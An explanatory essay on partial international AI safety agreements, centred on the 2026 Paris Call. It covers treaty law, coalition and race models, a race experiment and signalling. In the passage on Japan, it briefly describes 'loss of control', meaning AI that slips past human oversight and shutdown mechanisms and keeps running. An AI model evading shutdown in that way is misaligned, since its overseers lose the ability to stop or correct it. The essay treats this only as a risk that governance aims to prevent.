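# How partial international agreements on AI safety affect those who do not sign

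## What a partial agreement is and who stands outside it

Six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting French President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris and by video. The joint text covers how to test and control the most capable AI systems. The United States and Japan took part in the talks but did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026).

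A partial agreement is one, binding or not, that some but not all of the actors able to affect its goal have joined. The Paris Call is an example. An outsider is a state or developer that could affect the goal but has not joined. Both definitions depend on the goal. If the goal is a common format for test results, a few governments and companies can achieve most of this among themselves. If the goal is that nobody anywhere loses control of a highly capable AI system, every developer able to train such a system matters, and a single one outside the agreement could prevent it from succeeding. A country with no large AI developer and no say over the chips or data centres that developers use is hardly an outsider in this sense, even if it refuses to sign.

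Agreements on AI safety usually call for restraint, meaning a burdensome safety measure such as slower training, outside testing or a halt at some threshold of capability. The signatories bear the burden, but how much they benefit depends heavily on whether outsiders take up the restricted work themselves, hold back too, or carry on as they would have without the agreement. The last possibility, which is easy to forget, is surprisingly hard to rule out.

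### Signing and being a party

A state that has signed a treaty is often not yet a party to it in law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how states make and leave treaties, defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force (Article 2). A signature can express that consent if the negotiating states agreed that it should (Article 12). Otherwise the state may have to ratify, a separate act that confirms its consent (Article 14). A state that has signed but not yet ratified must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party (Article 18). For example, a government that signed a treaty capping the size of training runs, then launched a run far above the cap while its parliament debated ratification, would probably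 breach that duty, whereas a government that had never signed would not.

The Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so calling a document a "declaration" or a "pact" does not determine whether it is legally binding. The text of the Paris Call in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has no clause on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal, and the Dutch government files it under diplomatic statements. The text promises "strict compliance" with safety standards but contains no procedure for holding signatories to that promise. Its form points to a political commitment rather than a legal one.

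Even the membership of such a text can be unclear. States that ratify a treaty usually exchange or deposit formal documents, which provide a record, but government websites publish conflicting lists for the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company on the Canadian list. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, so timing may explain some of the differences. Timing does not explain Japan's inclusion well, because its government was telling reporters on 10 November that it had not decided. The British government's press release, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), records that the prime minister joined the meeting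 but does not mention a signature. The United States and Japan are clear cases of non-signature, while Britain's status is unclear.

### Five ways to be outside

A refuser declines to join and publicly objects to the agreement or its content. The United States under President Trump is the closest example. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries including China, France and India signed a statement on open and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States did not sign, and Vice President J. D. Vance criticised excessive regulation in a speech there. In September 2026 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes the post as evidence that he sees no need for international guardrails. These objections are to regulation and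 outside control in general more than to particular clauses, so it is hard to see how redrafting could meet them.

Japan is an abstainer because it stayed out without opposing the content. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the government was still considering its response and that it was too early to prejudge a particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told the Paris meeting that Japan shared the goal of making frontier AI safe and that there were various ways to achieve it. Abstention is harder to interpret than refusal because it could reflect doubts about the text, reluctance to break with an ally that also stayed out, or simply unfinished work in the ministries.

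Some states are outside an agreement because they were not allowed to join. A state can join a treaty that others have already made, which is called accession, but under Article 15 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it can do so only if the treaty provides for it, the negotiating states agreed to it, or all the parties agree to it later. Two governments with leading developers could therefore write a treaty between themselves and keep it closed. Nobody could then infer a third government's views from its absence, and a list of signatories would not show whether that government had refused to join or had never been invited.

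A latecomer joins after the agreement is in force. The treaty binds it from the date its consent takes effect, and normally does not cover what it did earlier (Articles 24 and 28). A state could finish a very large training run in spring, accede in summer, and have no obligations for that run unless the treaty provided otherwise. But a state that waits lets others write the terms, including any amendments made before it joins, which it accepts by default (Article 40). An observer can identify a latecomer only after it joins. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that on 22 September 2026 Britain had not signed a Finland-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. Nobody could have known that day whether Britain was abstaining or would sign later.

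Finally, a state can join and then withdraw. A party may withdraw from a treaty only as the treaty or the Convention allows, and it normally has to leave the whole treaty, not just the clauses it dislikes (Articles 42 and 44). Withdrawal does not release it from duties it has under international law independently of the treaty (Article 43). A non-binding declaration may have no withdrawal procedure, and a signatory can just stop following it, possibly without telling anyone. Unlike other outsiders, a state that leaves may know the signatories' testing methods and have seen their incident reports, and the signatories may have made plans that rely on its restraint.

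### When a developer and its government part ways

A treaty puts duties on states, and a company comes under those duties only when its government passes them on through a law, a licence or a contract. A government that fails to do so is in breach and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse (Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties), but the company may have done nothing unlawful. Under a non-binding accord, the government has no legal duty to pass anything on. China, France, Germany and India signed one such accord, the February 2025 Paris statement, but the leaders of the technology industry did not, according to a Lithuanian report, tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*.

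The reverse happened in November 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call but the US government, Google and Meta did not, as Stanciuc reported. Companies can make some commitments without their government. The developers who signed agreed to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and they can do this without any action by the US government.

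Other parts of the text in Government.nl depend on state action. The signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. For an American company the obvious authorities are American ones, so a government that has not signed largely decides what the commitment requires. Policy makers, not companies, promise secure channels for whistleblowers, so an OpenAI employee gains nothing from that clause while the United States has not made the promise. The United States is therefore only partly outside the agreement, since much of its industry has committed to shutdown mechanisms but the country as a whole has not joined the commitments on legal oversight.

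### The third-state rule

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that is not a party to it (a "third state") unless that state consents.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, consent works differently for duties and for rights. A duty arises for a non-party only if the parties intend the treaty to create it and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing (Article 35). A right also requires the non-party's assent, but the law presumes assent until there is a sign to the contrary (Article 36). Suppose the parties to a treaty agree to give any state the right to warnings of serious AI incidents, on condition that it keeps them confidential. A non-party could claim the warnings without signing anything, as long as it kept them confidential. The treaty could not oblige it to report its own incidents unless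 it agreed in writing. If it did agree, the parties could not change that duty without its consent, unless they and the non-party had agreed otherwise (Article 37).

International law makes it easier for a treaty to give outsiders benefits than to impose obligations on them. A state that has accepted no obligation can therefore legally free ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself. The main exception is that a treaty rule can come to bind third states as custom, as Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties recognizes.

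A non-binding accord creates no legal duties, even for its signatories. Suppose Google, which has not signed the Paris Call, were to adopt the outside testing that the Call describes. The accord could not have obliged it to do so. Any influence the accord had must have come from changing what Google stood to gain or lose, what its managers believed about the danger, or what they thought others were doing and expected of them.

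### Beliefs, expectations and conduct

An agreement might change an outsider's beliefs about the risk (how likely and how bad the harm would be), its expectations about others, and its conduct (whether it exercises restraint). Expectations can be empirical, meaning beliefs about what others will do, or normative, meaning beliefs about what others think one ought to do.

A country that stays out of an agreement may still share the signatories' concerns and act on them, though people often assume otherwise. Japan did not sign, but Takaichi told the Paris meeting that "loss of control" was a new security challenge alongside AI-enabled cyberattacks. ASCII.jp explains the phrase as AI that slips past human oversight and shutdown mechanisms and keeps running, so that regaining control becomes extremely difficult. Her stated belief was close to that of the signatories, and she also described a review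 of Japan's AI law and related rules to deal with the new problems.

Japan's case describes only one point in time, but a hypothetical case can show how an agreement changes an outsider's expectations and conduct without changing its beliefs about how dangerous AI is. A developer outside an agreement learns that its three closest rivals will now put every new model through two months of outside testing. Its managers think AI is just as dangerous as they did before, but they now expect the rivals to release later. They respond, perhaps by spending the extra time on their own tests, or perhaps by rushing out a model to take the market.

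A published evaluation might convince a government that some models can evade shutdown, but the government might still change nothing because it expects nobody else to hold back and sees no point in doing so alone. A study that looked only at conduct would record no effect, even though the new belief might matter a good deal once more states were ready to sign.

### Telling an effect from a difference that was already there

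Britain did not sign the February 2025 statement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, Associated Press reported. There is no good reason to credit the 2025 statement for this proposal, since any of several other developments could explain it. Britain changed prime ministers after the statement. Burnham cited an assessment by the country's own AI Security Institute, and said that AI systems building better AI systems had come much closer in recent months. He also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack that hobbled a government department.

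Developers that sign an agreement already differ from those that do not, so comparing the two groups afterwards can give a badly misleading picture of what signing achieved. In an invented example, six of ten developers sign an agreement on outside testing, largely those for whom signing requires little change. Before the agreement, these six already test each new model for an average of six weeks, and the other four for two weeks. A year after the signing, the signatories test for eight weeks and the outsiders for three. A naive comparison would credit signing with the whole five-week gap, although four of those weeks were there beforehand.

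What about the outsiders' extra week? The effect of the agreement on them is a difference between two quantities:

effect on outsiders = (their restraint with the agreement) − (their restraint, over the same period, had there been no agreement)

Only the first quantity, three weeks, is observable. If a frightening incident would have led the outsiders to test for three weeks anyway, the agreement had no effect. If competition would have cut their testing to one week, the agreement added two weeks. If they would have reached four weeks on their own, the agreement reduced their testing by a week, even though testing went up. Comparing states before and after they join or leave does not solve the problem, because they choose when to do so. A state may well join just when restraint has become easy for it, or leave just when restraint has become difficult.

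The usual remedy is a comparison group that was on the same path and that the policy did not touch. There may be no such group here, because the agreement acts directly on the signatories, and if it also influences outsiders, none of them is a clean comparison. The best substitute is probably to compare outsiders who are more exposed to the agreement with those who are less exposed. Suppose two groups of outside developers tested for two weeks before the agreement. Testing then rises to four weeks in the group whose closest competitors signed, and to three weeks in the group whose closest competitors did not. The extra week estimates the effect of greater exposure, assuming the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Several years of earlier data in which they did so would make this assumption more believable. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a new chief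 executive at one of them could still affect the result more than the agreement does.

Random assignment removes the selection problem. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly choose which participants face partners who have committed themselves, so that the groups differ beforehand only by chance. Nobody can do this with states, and applying laboratory results to them requires further argument.

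For states and companies, another kind of evidence, more modest but perhaps more useful, is restraint with features specific to a particular agreement. The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. If they settle on a format and Google or Meta starts using it without signing, a general scare about AI would not explain that choice. Minutes or testimony showing that managers discussed the accord before deciding would strengthen the case. Even then, the evidence might show only that the accord changed how an outsider reports its tests, not whether it tests more than it otherwise would have.

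## Incentives: when restraint by some makes others race or hold back

Nobody can force a sovereign state to sign a treaty, so economists who study treaties ask when a state would gain by signing. They call an agreement self-enforcing if its members stay in because leaving would make them worse off. Scott Barrett published a standard model of such agreements, for environmental treaties, in 1994. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), which reviews this line of work, describes a two-stage game. Each state first decides whether to join. The signatories then choose what is best for the group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

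A group of signatories is a stable coalition if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists used this test in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels, which have a similar problem because every producer likes the high price but would rather its rivals cut output.

### Ten identical states

Suppose ten identical states could each delay their largest AI training runs for outside testing. A state that delays loses 10 units of benefit but reduces a danger that all ten share. The reduction is worth 3 units to each of the ten, including the state that delays. A state that delays alone therefore ends up 7 units worse off.

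If *k* states hold back:

each member earns 3*k* − 10

each outsider earns 3*k*

An agreement needs at least four members for them to gain from it. With three, each member would lose 1. With four, each member earns 2, while each of the six outsiders earns 12 without doing anything.

If one member left, the other three would each lose 1 if they kept to the agreement, so they would stop. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 2, so it does better to stay. A fifth state would get 5 by joining, but it already gets 12 outside, so it stays out. The coalition of four is therefore stable.

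The six outsiders are free riding on the four members' restraint. A group of five would not last, because a member could leave while the other four stayed and earn 12 rather than 5. Larger groups would not last either. A state that joins gives up 10 and gets only 3 back, so each further outsider loses 7 by signing, no matter how many have already signed. If all ten joined, each would earn 20, more than the 12 that outsiders earn when four sign. But once nine are in, the tenth can earn 27 by staying out. The stable coalition of four produces a total gain of 80, compared with 200 for full membership.

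The coalition of four survives only because, if one member left, the others would abandon restraint. If the other three would continue regardless, a state could leave and earn 9 rather than 2. Signatories that promise restraint whatever others do may therefore be easier to exploit than those whose promises depend on one another. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing agreements can achieve a lot of cooperation only when cooperation would benefit the world little.

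### When outsiders respond

The outsiders in this example carry on as before, but in reality restraint by signatories might lead outsiders to do more of the restricted activity, which economists call leakage. A bank that cannot get a new model from a signatory's developer might buy one from an outsider's developer, which might spend the revenue on a larger training run. Restraint could also spread. If customers come to expect two months of outside testing, an outsider may find it profitable to offer some.

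If outsiders undo 40% of each member's restraint, the benefit to each state falls from 3 to 1.8, and the smallest group that gains has six members. If outsiders instead add restraint worth 40% of each member's, the benefit rises to 4.2, and three members are enough.

| Outsiders' response | Benefit to each state from one member's restraint | Smallest group that gains | Each member earns | Net restraint, in units of one state's |
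|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Undo 40% | 1.8 | 6 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Add 40% | 4.2 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Net restraint is nearly the same in every row. Members break even once it is worth 10 to each of them, which takes a little over three states' worth. How outsiders respond determines how many states must sign to reach that level. So in this model, the response matters more for whether an agreement can form than for how much it achieves.

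If leakage were so heavy that outsiders undid 70% of each member's restraint, the benefit would be 0.9, and no partial agreement could work, because even with nine members each would lose. An agreement among all ten would have no outsiders to leak to, so each state would earn 20. If one state left, restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the other nine, so they would stop and the state that left would earn nothing. The complete agreement would therefore be stable, but each state would have to trust that all the others would sign.

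The example treats states as identical, but in reality it matters which states sign, not just how many. It also makes restraint all or nothing, counts the fourth state's contribution as much as the first's, and keeps the leakage rate the same whether there are seven outsiders or one. It has no payments for joining or penalties for staying out. It assumes that everyone keeps their promises and that others can see this. The last assumption may be less unrealistic when there are few developers. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that violations are easier to observe when there are few labs, though each deal still takes resources to set up and verify.

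### What is different about an AI race

An outsider in the ten-state example benefits from the signatories' restraint but takes nothing from them. In an AI race, it might use the time to catch up and then win customers or military advantages that the signatories would otherwise have kept. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma in which each gives up verifying its AI systems to preserve its relative capability. The loss from restraint then depends on how close the outsiders are and how much goes to the winner, rather than being fixed at 10.

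A single country outside an AI agreement could undo all of the signatories' gains by losing control of an AI system, whereas a country outside a climate treaty can offset some of the members' cuts by emitting more. But the country outside the AI agreement would probably suffer from the accident too, so it has some reason of its own to be careful.

### An outsider that keeps racing

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models a leading country that slows down while a follower six months behind keeps racing. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,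 and presents the numbers as a scenario rather than an estimate.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. If the leader halts with a capability gap *G*, the follower closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month by its own research and a fixed fraction *δ* of whatever gap remains by diffusion. It catches up after

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

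Diffusion fades as the gap closes because the follower has less left to learn, so a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its original lead. In Gan's calibration, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion and takes 12 months to catch up, while a follower that relied on its own research alone would take six.

That gives the leader some room for restraint. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance falls to 29%. Nearly all of this benefit depends on the assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger from the other, for example through some defensive intervention. If the follower's programme runs to completion instead, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

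The type of restraint matters too. In the model, one rule slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling, and another makes its researchers use an AI model from some months earlier. On the leader's own path, these rules cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively, but with the follower racing alongside, they raise the global chance from 80% to 97% and 87%. Both rules delay the leader mostly near the end, so the follower can catch up just when AI is most capable and dangerous. A rule that holds the leader's capability research at 5% of its computing power throughout, with 25% for safety, spreads the delay out and lowers the global chance to 41%.

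In these simulations, Gan assumes that the follower races at full speed and that its safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate, whatever the leader does. The model therefore cannot show that restraint makes an outsider race. It shows what restraint would be worth if the outsider raced anyway, which is probably the case a cautious government would want to plan for.

### Rivals that adjust their speed

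A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), models rivals that can respond. Three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab has some value as a business, and one wins an extra prize for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning that prize.

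Each lab decides whether another month of delay is worth the reduction in danger. For the industry as a whole, the reduction needs to exceed only the monthly discount rate *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A racing lab has a higher hurdle:

hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than *r* because a lab counts only its own share of the damage it might cause by moving fast. The second term reflects the incentive to win the prize. With three labs, the terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, so a lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative danger by about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times the reduction that would justify the delay for the industry as a whole. If the labs race, they put half their computing power into capability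 research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would put in 0.06%, take 69 months instead of 18, and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Suppose only one lab adopts the slow pace. The other two, in effect outsiders to a one-member agreement, hold back somewhat, from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. So the model produces the opposite of leakage, but the outsiders' response is much too weak to make up for their not signing. The lab that slowed would also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge of this kind would not last.

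When one of three labs drops back, each remaining lab's chance of winning the prize rises from a third towards a half, which has two opposing effects. A head start shifts the odds most when the contest is even, which encourages rivals to speed up. But a lab that already expects to win half the time has more to lose in a catastrophe, and slightly better odds add proportionally less to its expected payoff, which encourages it to slow down. The second effect is stronger if the prize is large, and the first is stronger if it is small. With three labs, the two effects balance when the prize is three times each lab's ordinary business value, which is exactly the value in Gan's baseline. Rivals then ignore a small amount of restraint and slow down only when the restraint is large. A moderately different guess about the prize could reverse the response to a small step.

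The model also separates restraint on speed from extra safety work. If a signatory tests more but arrives no later, an outsider's chance of winning and best choice of speed stay the same. Gan applies similar reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026 and which calls for controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would race faster, with 75% of their computing power going into capability research. The extra safety work would still help a good deal, but less than if speed stayed the same.

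These results depend heavily on how dangerous full-speed development is. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% rather than 75%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about 12%, no value of *κ* can explain why labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, though those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff. Gan also fixes each lab's safety effort and has each lab choose one research share for the whole period, so a rival cannot wait to see whether a pledge holds before deciding how fast to go.

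Gan describes two other 2026 models that suggest further factors an outsider might weigh. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance towards a rising safety threshold while sharing a risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to pace themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry's resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed. If both are right, an outsider is most likely to hold back when it thinks the danger is high, has few rivals, and can see what they are doing.

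### How a shrinking lead can drive signatories out

Outsiders can also end an agreement without inducing any member to cheat. In the ten-state example, suppose each member that practices restraint loses a further 3 by falling behind outsiders. Each of the four members now has a net loss of 1, so they abandon restraint. If a fifth state joined, the agreement would hold, because each of the five would have a net gain of 2. A sixth and seventh state could still stay outside.

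The lead can shrink even while everyone keeps to the terms. The second half of *Agreements Have a Clock* studies a pause between two countries, with no country outside it. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that races secretly while the other pauses gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time. If the other finds out and restarts, both are racing again and each gets 1.

Inspectors must make cheating unprofitable within the response window, the time before the cheater catches up. Gan shows that this takes at least 0.383/*w* findings a month, where *w* is the window in months. The countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, because beyond that inspections cost them more than they gain from cooperation. Both limits can be met only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

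The follower's window starts at 12 months, then shrinks to 8.6 months by month 12 of the pause and 5.7 by month 24. It shrinks because both countries keep adding chips and data centres without using them to train stronger models, so a programme that starts later can move faster. From month 18.9, cooperation is no longer worth its cost, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out the agreement from the start, while halving it keeps the agreement viable to month 31.8. If the countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation lasts to month 25.5. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost the agreement could never begin.

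Gan acknowledges that the payoffs in this game are invented, so the dates are illustrations. The mechanism does not depend on the dates, and it should apply more strongly to an outsider, because an outsider has not promised to pause and no one has a right to inspect its data centres. The signatories would have to rely on their lead and on chip controls. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that such controls work only for a time, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs.

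Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what signatories should do about this. The paper is qualitative, with no formal model, and supposes that the NATO states and China agree to cap the computing power used to train an AI system, while some states with much less, but not negligible, capacity stay outside. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that a signatory can leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The withdrawal clause is there largely because of the outsiders, and Finke would omit it if none of them had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

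The four months' notice is based on a scenario in which an outsider that is far behind buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest such project to date took about four months, so the signatories could free themselves from the cap before the outsider was ready. This assumes that they detect construction when it starts. By Gan's figures, a follower that started catching up two years into a pause would draw level in 5.7 months. If the leader had to give four months' notice, it would have under two months to detect the follower's progress and decide whether to give it.

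An explicit clause is safer for a state worried about outsiders than relying on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider's progress is one of the likelier ways to meet that test. But the change must be one that the parties did not foresee, and governments that had discussed outsiders during the negotiations could hardly claim that. However, an explicit clause also gives every other signatory a reason to think the agreement may not last.

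At least one country has left a treaty because of states outside it. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the development of protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Russia had not provoked the withdrawal, although Bush also cited the changed relationship since the collapse of the Soviet Union.

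Finke takes the outsiders' ambitions as given and does not ask whether the agreement would change them. Finke expects signatories to press others to join, which would reduce the problem, but deliberately plans for the case where that fails.

### From simulated developers to an experiment

Before these papers, much of the modelling was evolutionary, with simulated developers copying whichever strategies had been succeeding. Han and colleagues' *To Regulate or Not* (2020) applied this method to a race in which unsafe development is faster but riskier. LaCroix and Mohseni's *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) applied it to voluntary AI ethics agreements and found cooperation more viable in small groups where it requires little sacrifice and members think the risk of failure is high. A later model by Han and colleagues, first released in 2021, let developers choose whether to make a binding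 safety commitment, with sanctions for those who broke it. Developers who stayed out faced no sanction, yet the option still improved outcomes in the short races studied. All of these results come from assumed rules of imitation, which nobody had checked against how people behave in such a race.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an AI race experiment with 471 people recruited online, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Of these, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.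 The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner risked a setback, which meant losing all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the treatment's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60% treatment had a 30% chance of a setback.

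Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe in all three treatments. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe just once against a Safe opponent would win outright and could expect about 99 points even in the 90% treatment. In the 10% treatment, there was little reason for mutual restraint, since two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each.

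Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. In the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is hard to interpret because the treatments ran in different months and 69% of participants in the 10% treatment were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

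The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis, so they deserve less confidence than a successful prediction would. The clearest finding is that participants tended to follow their opponent. In one model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading this as causal, because each choice also reflects everything that happened earlier in the race.

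The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of switching to Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the model leaves out participants' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead a little more likely to choose Unsafe again.

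The experiment did not test an agreement, since players could not make commitments and no group of signatories faced an outsider. A setback hurt only the winner, so one player's carelessness could not harm the other, and neither could free ride on the other's caution. Applying the results to states or companies is therefore speculative, but they suggest what to look for.

An outsider that is behind may face two opposing pressures. If it copies its rivals as the participants did, visible restraint by the signatories would encourage it to hold back too. But being behind would push it to go faster, especially if the signatories kept their lead. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that being two steps behind a Safe opponent had about the same effect as being level with an Unsafe one. Signatories with a large lead might therefore get less restraint in return than signatories whose outside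 rivals are close behind.

The results are more encouraging about an outsider that is ahead and has been developing safely, because participants in that position were the least inclined to switch to Unsafe. But participants who had just chosen Unsafe showed no sign of choosing it less once they had a lead, so the results are less encouraging about an outsider that got ahead by cutting corners.

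## What outsiders infer about the risk from who signs and who does not

In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, the researchers told participants how risky unsafe development was. A government outside an AI agreement has no such figure for the risk. The companies that build the most capable systems probably know more about the danger than the government does, so it can use their decisions about whether to sign as evidence of the risk.

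### How much a signature should change a belief

Suppose an outside government thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from the next generation of AI is severe. A leading developer has tested early versions and must decide whether to sign a pledge to delay its next release by six months. The government thinks there is an 80% chance the developer would sign if the risk is severe, and a 20% chance if it is not.

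Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is severe. In 100 such cases, the risk is severe in 20, and the developer signs in 16 of those. It also signs in 16 of the other 80, perhaps to please customers or regulators. Half of the 32 signatures come from cases of severe risk, so a signature should raise the government's estimate from 20% to 50%. The developer declines in 68 cases, and the risk is severe in only four of them, so not signing should lower the estimate to about 6%.

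Suppose a pledge has no deadline and no inspections, and a developer would sign it with probability 0.9 if the risk is severe and 0.7 if it is not. If outsiders initially put the chance of severe risk at 20%, they would expect 74 signatures in 100 such cases, 18 of them where the risk is severe. A signature therefore raises their estimate only from 20% to about 24%.

Signing a demanding pledge is evidence that a developer sees serious danger, because the demands deter a developer that sees little danger more than one that sees a lot. A pledge so ruinous that the developer would be equally unlikely to sign in either case would be no better as evidence than one that demands little.

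A refusal to sign the undemanding pledge would lower outsiders' estimate of the risk to about 8%, nearly as far as a refusal to sign the demanding one. Organisers who weaken a text to attract signatures therefore raise the estimate only a little with each signature, while each refusal still lowers it substantially, at least if outsiders think the refusal reflects a view of the risk.

With several developers, the evidence can cancel out. If two well-informed developers both sign the costly pledge, the government's estimate rises from 20% to 80%. If one signs and the other declines, it stays at 20%. The government would need to see six signatures on the cheap pledge to change its estimate as much as one on the costly pledge would.

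These calculations assume that the developers decide independently. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that soon after one company promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, the head of its main rival promised the same. If the rival was mainly trying not to look worse, its promise adds little to what outsiders can infer about the risk from the first.

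### Leading by example

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader can get rational people to follow her voluntarily when she has reasons to mislead them. In the model, as *Leading the Ignorant* describes it, the leader of a team knows how good a project is and gains from the others' effort. So they have little reason to believe her if she only tells them the project is good, but seeing her work hard on it can persuade them.

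*Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) tested this idea with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 18 rounds, a leader and a follower, paired at random, each chose whether to keep 40 pence or contribute it. A contribution paid both players the same amount, equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence. The leader always knew the amount. The researchers varied whether the follower knew it too, and whether the follower saw the leader's choice before choosing.

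The 30-pence rounds are the most revealing. A player who contributes loses 10 pence but gives the other player 30, so both do better if both contribute. A leader who cares only about money should contribute if that raises the chance that the follower contributes by at least about 33 percentage points.

When only the leader knew the amount, total contributions were about 50% higher if followers could see her choice. Followers copied a contribution 81% of the time and a refusal 92% of the time. Most leaders seem to have expected this, since in the 30-pence rounds they contributed 75% of the time when followers could see their choice and 15% of the time when followers could not.

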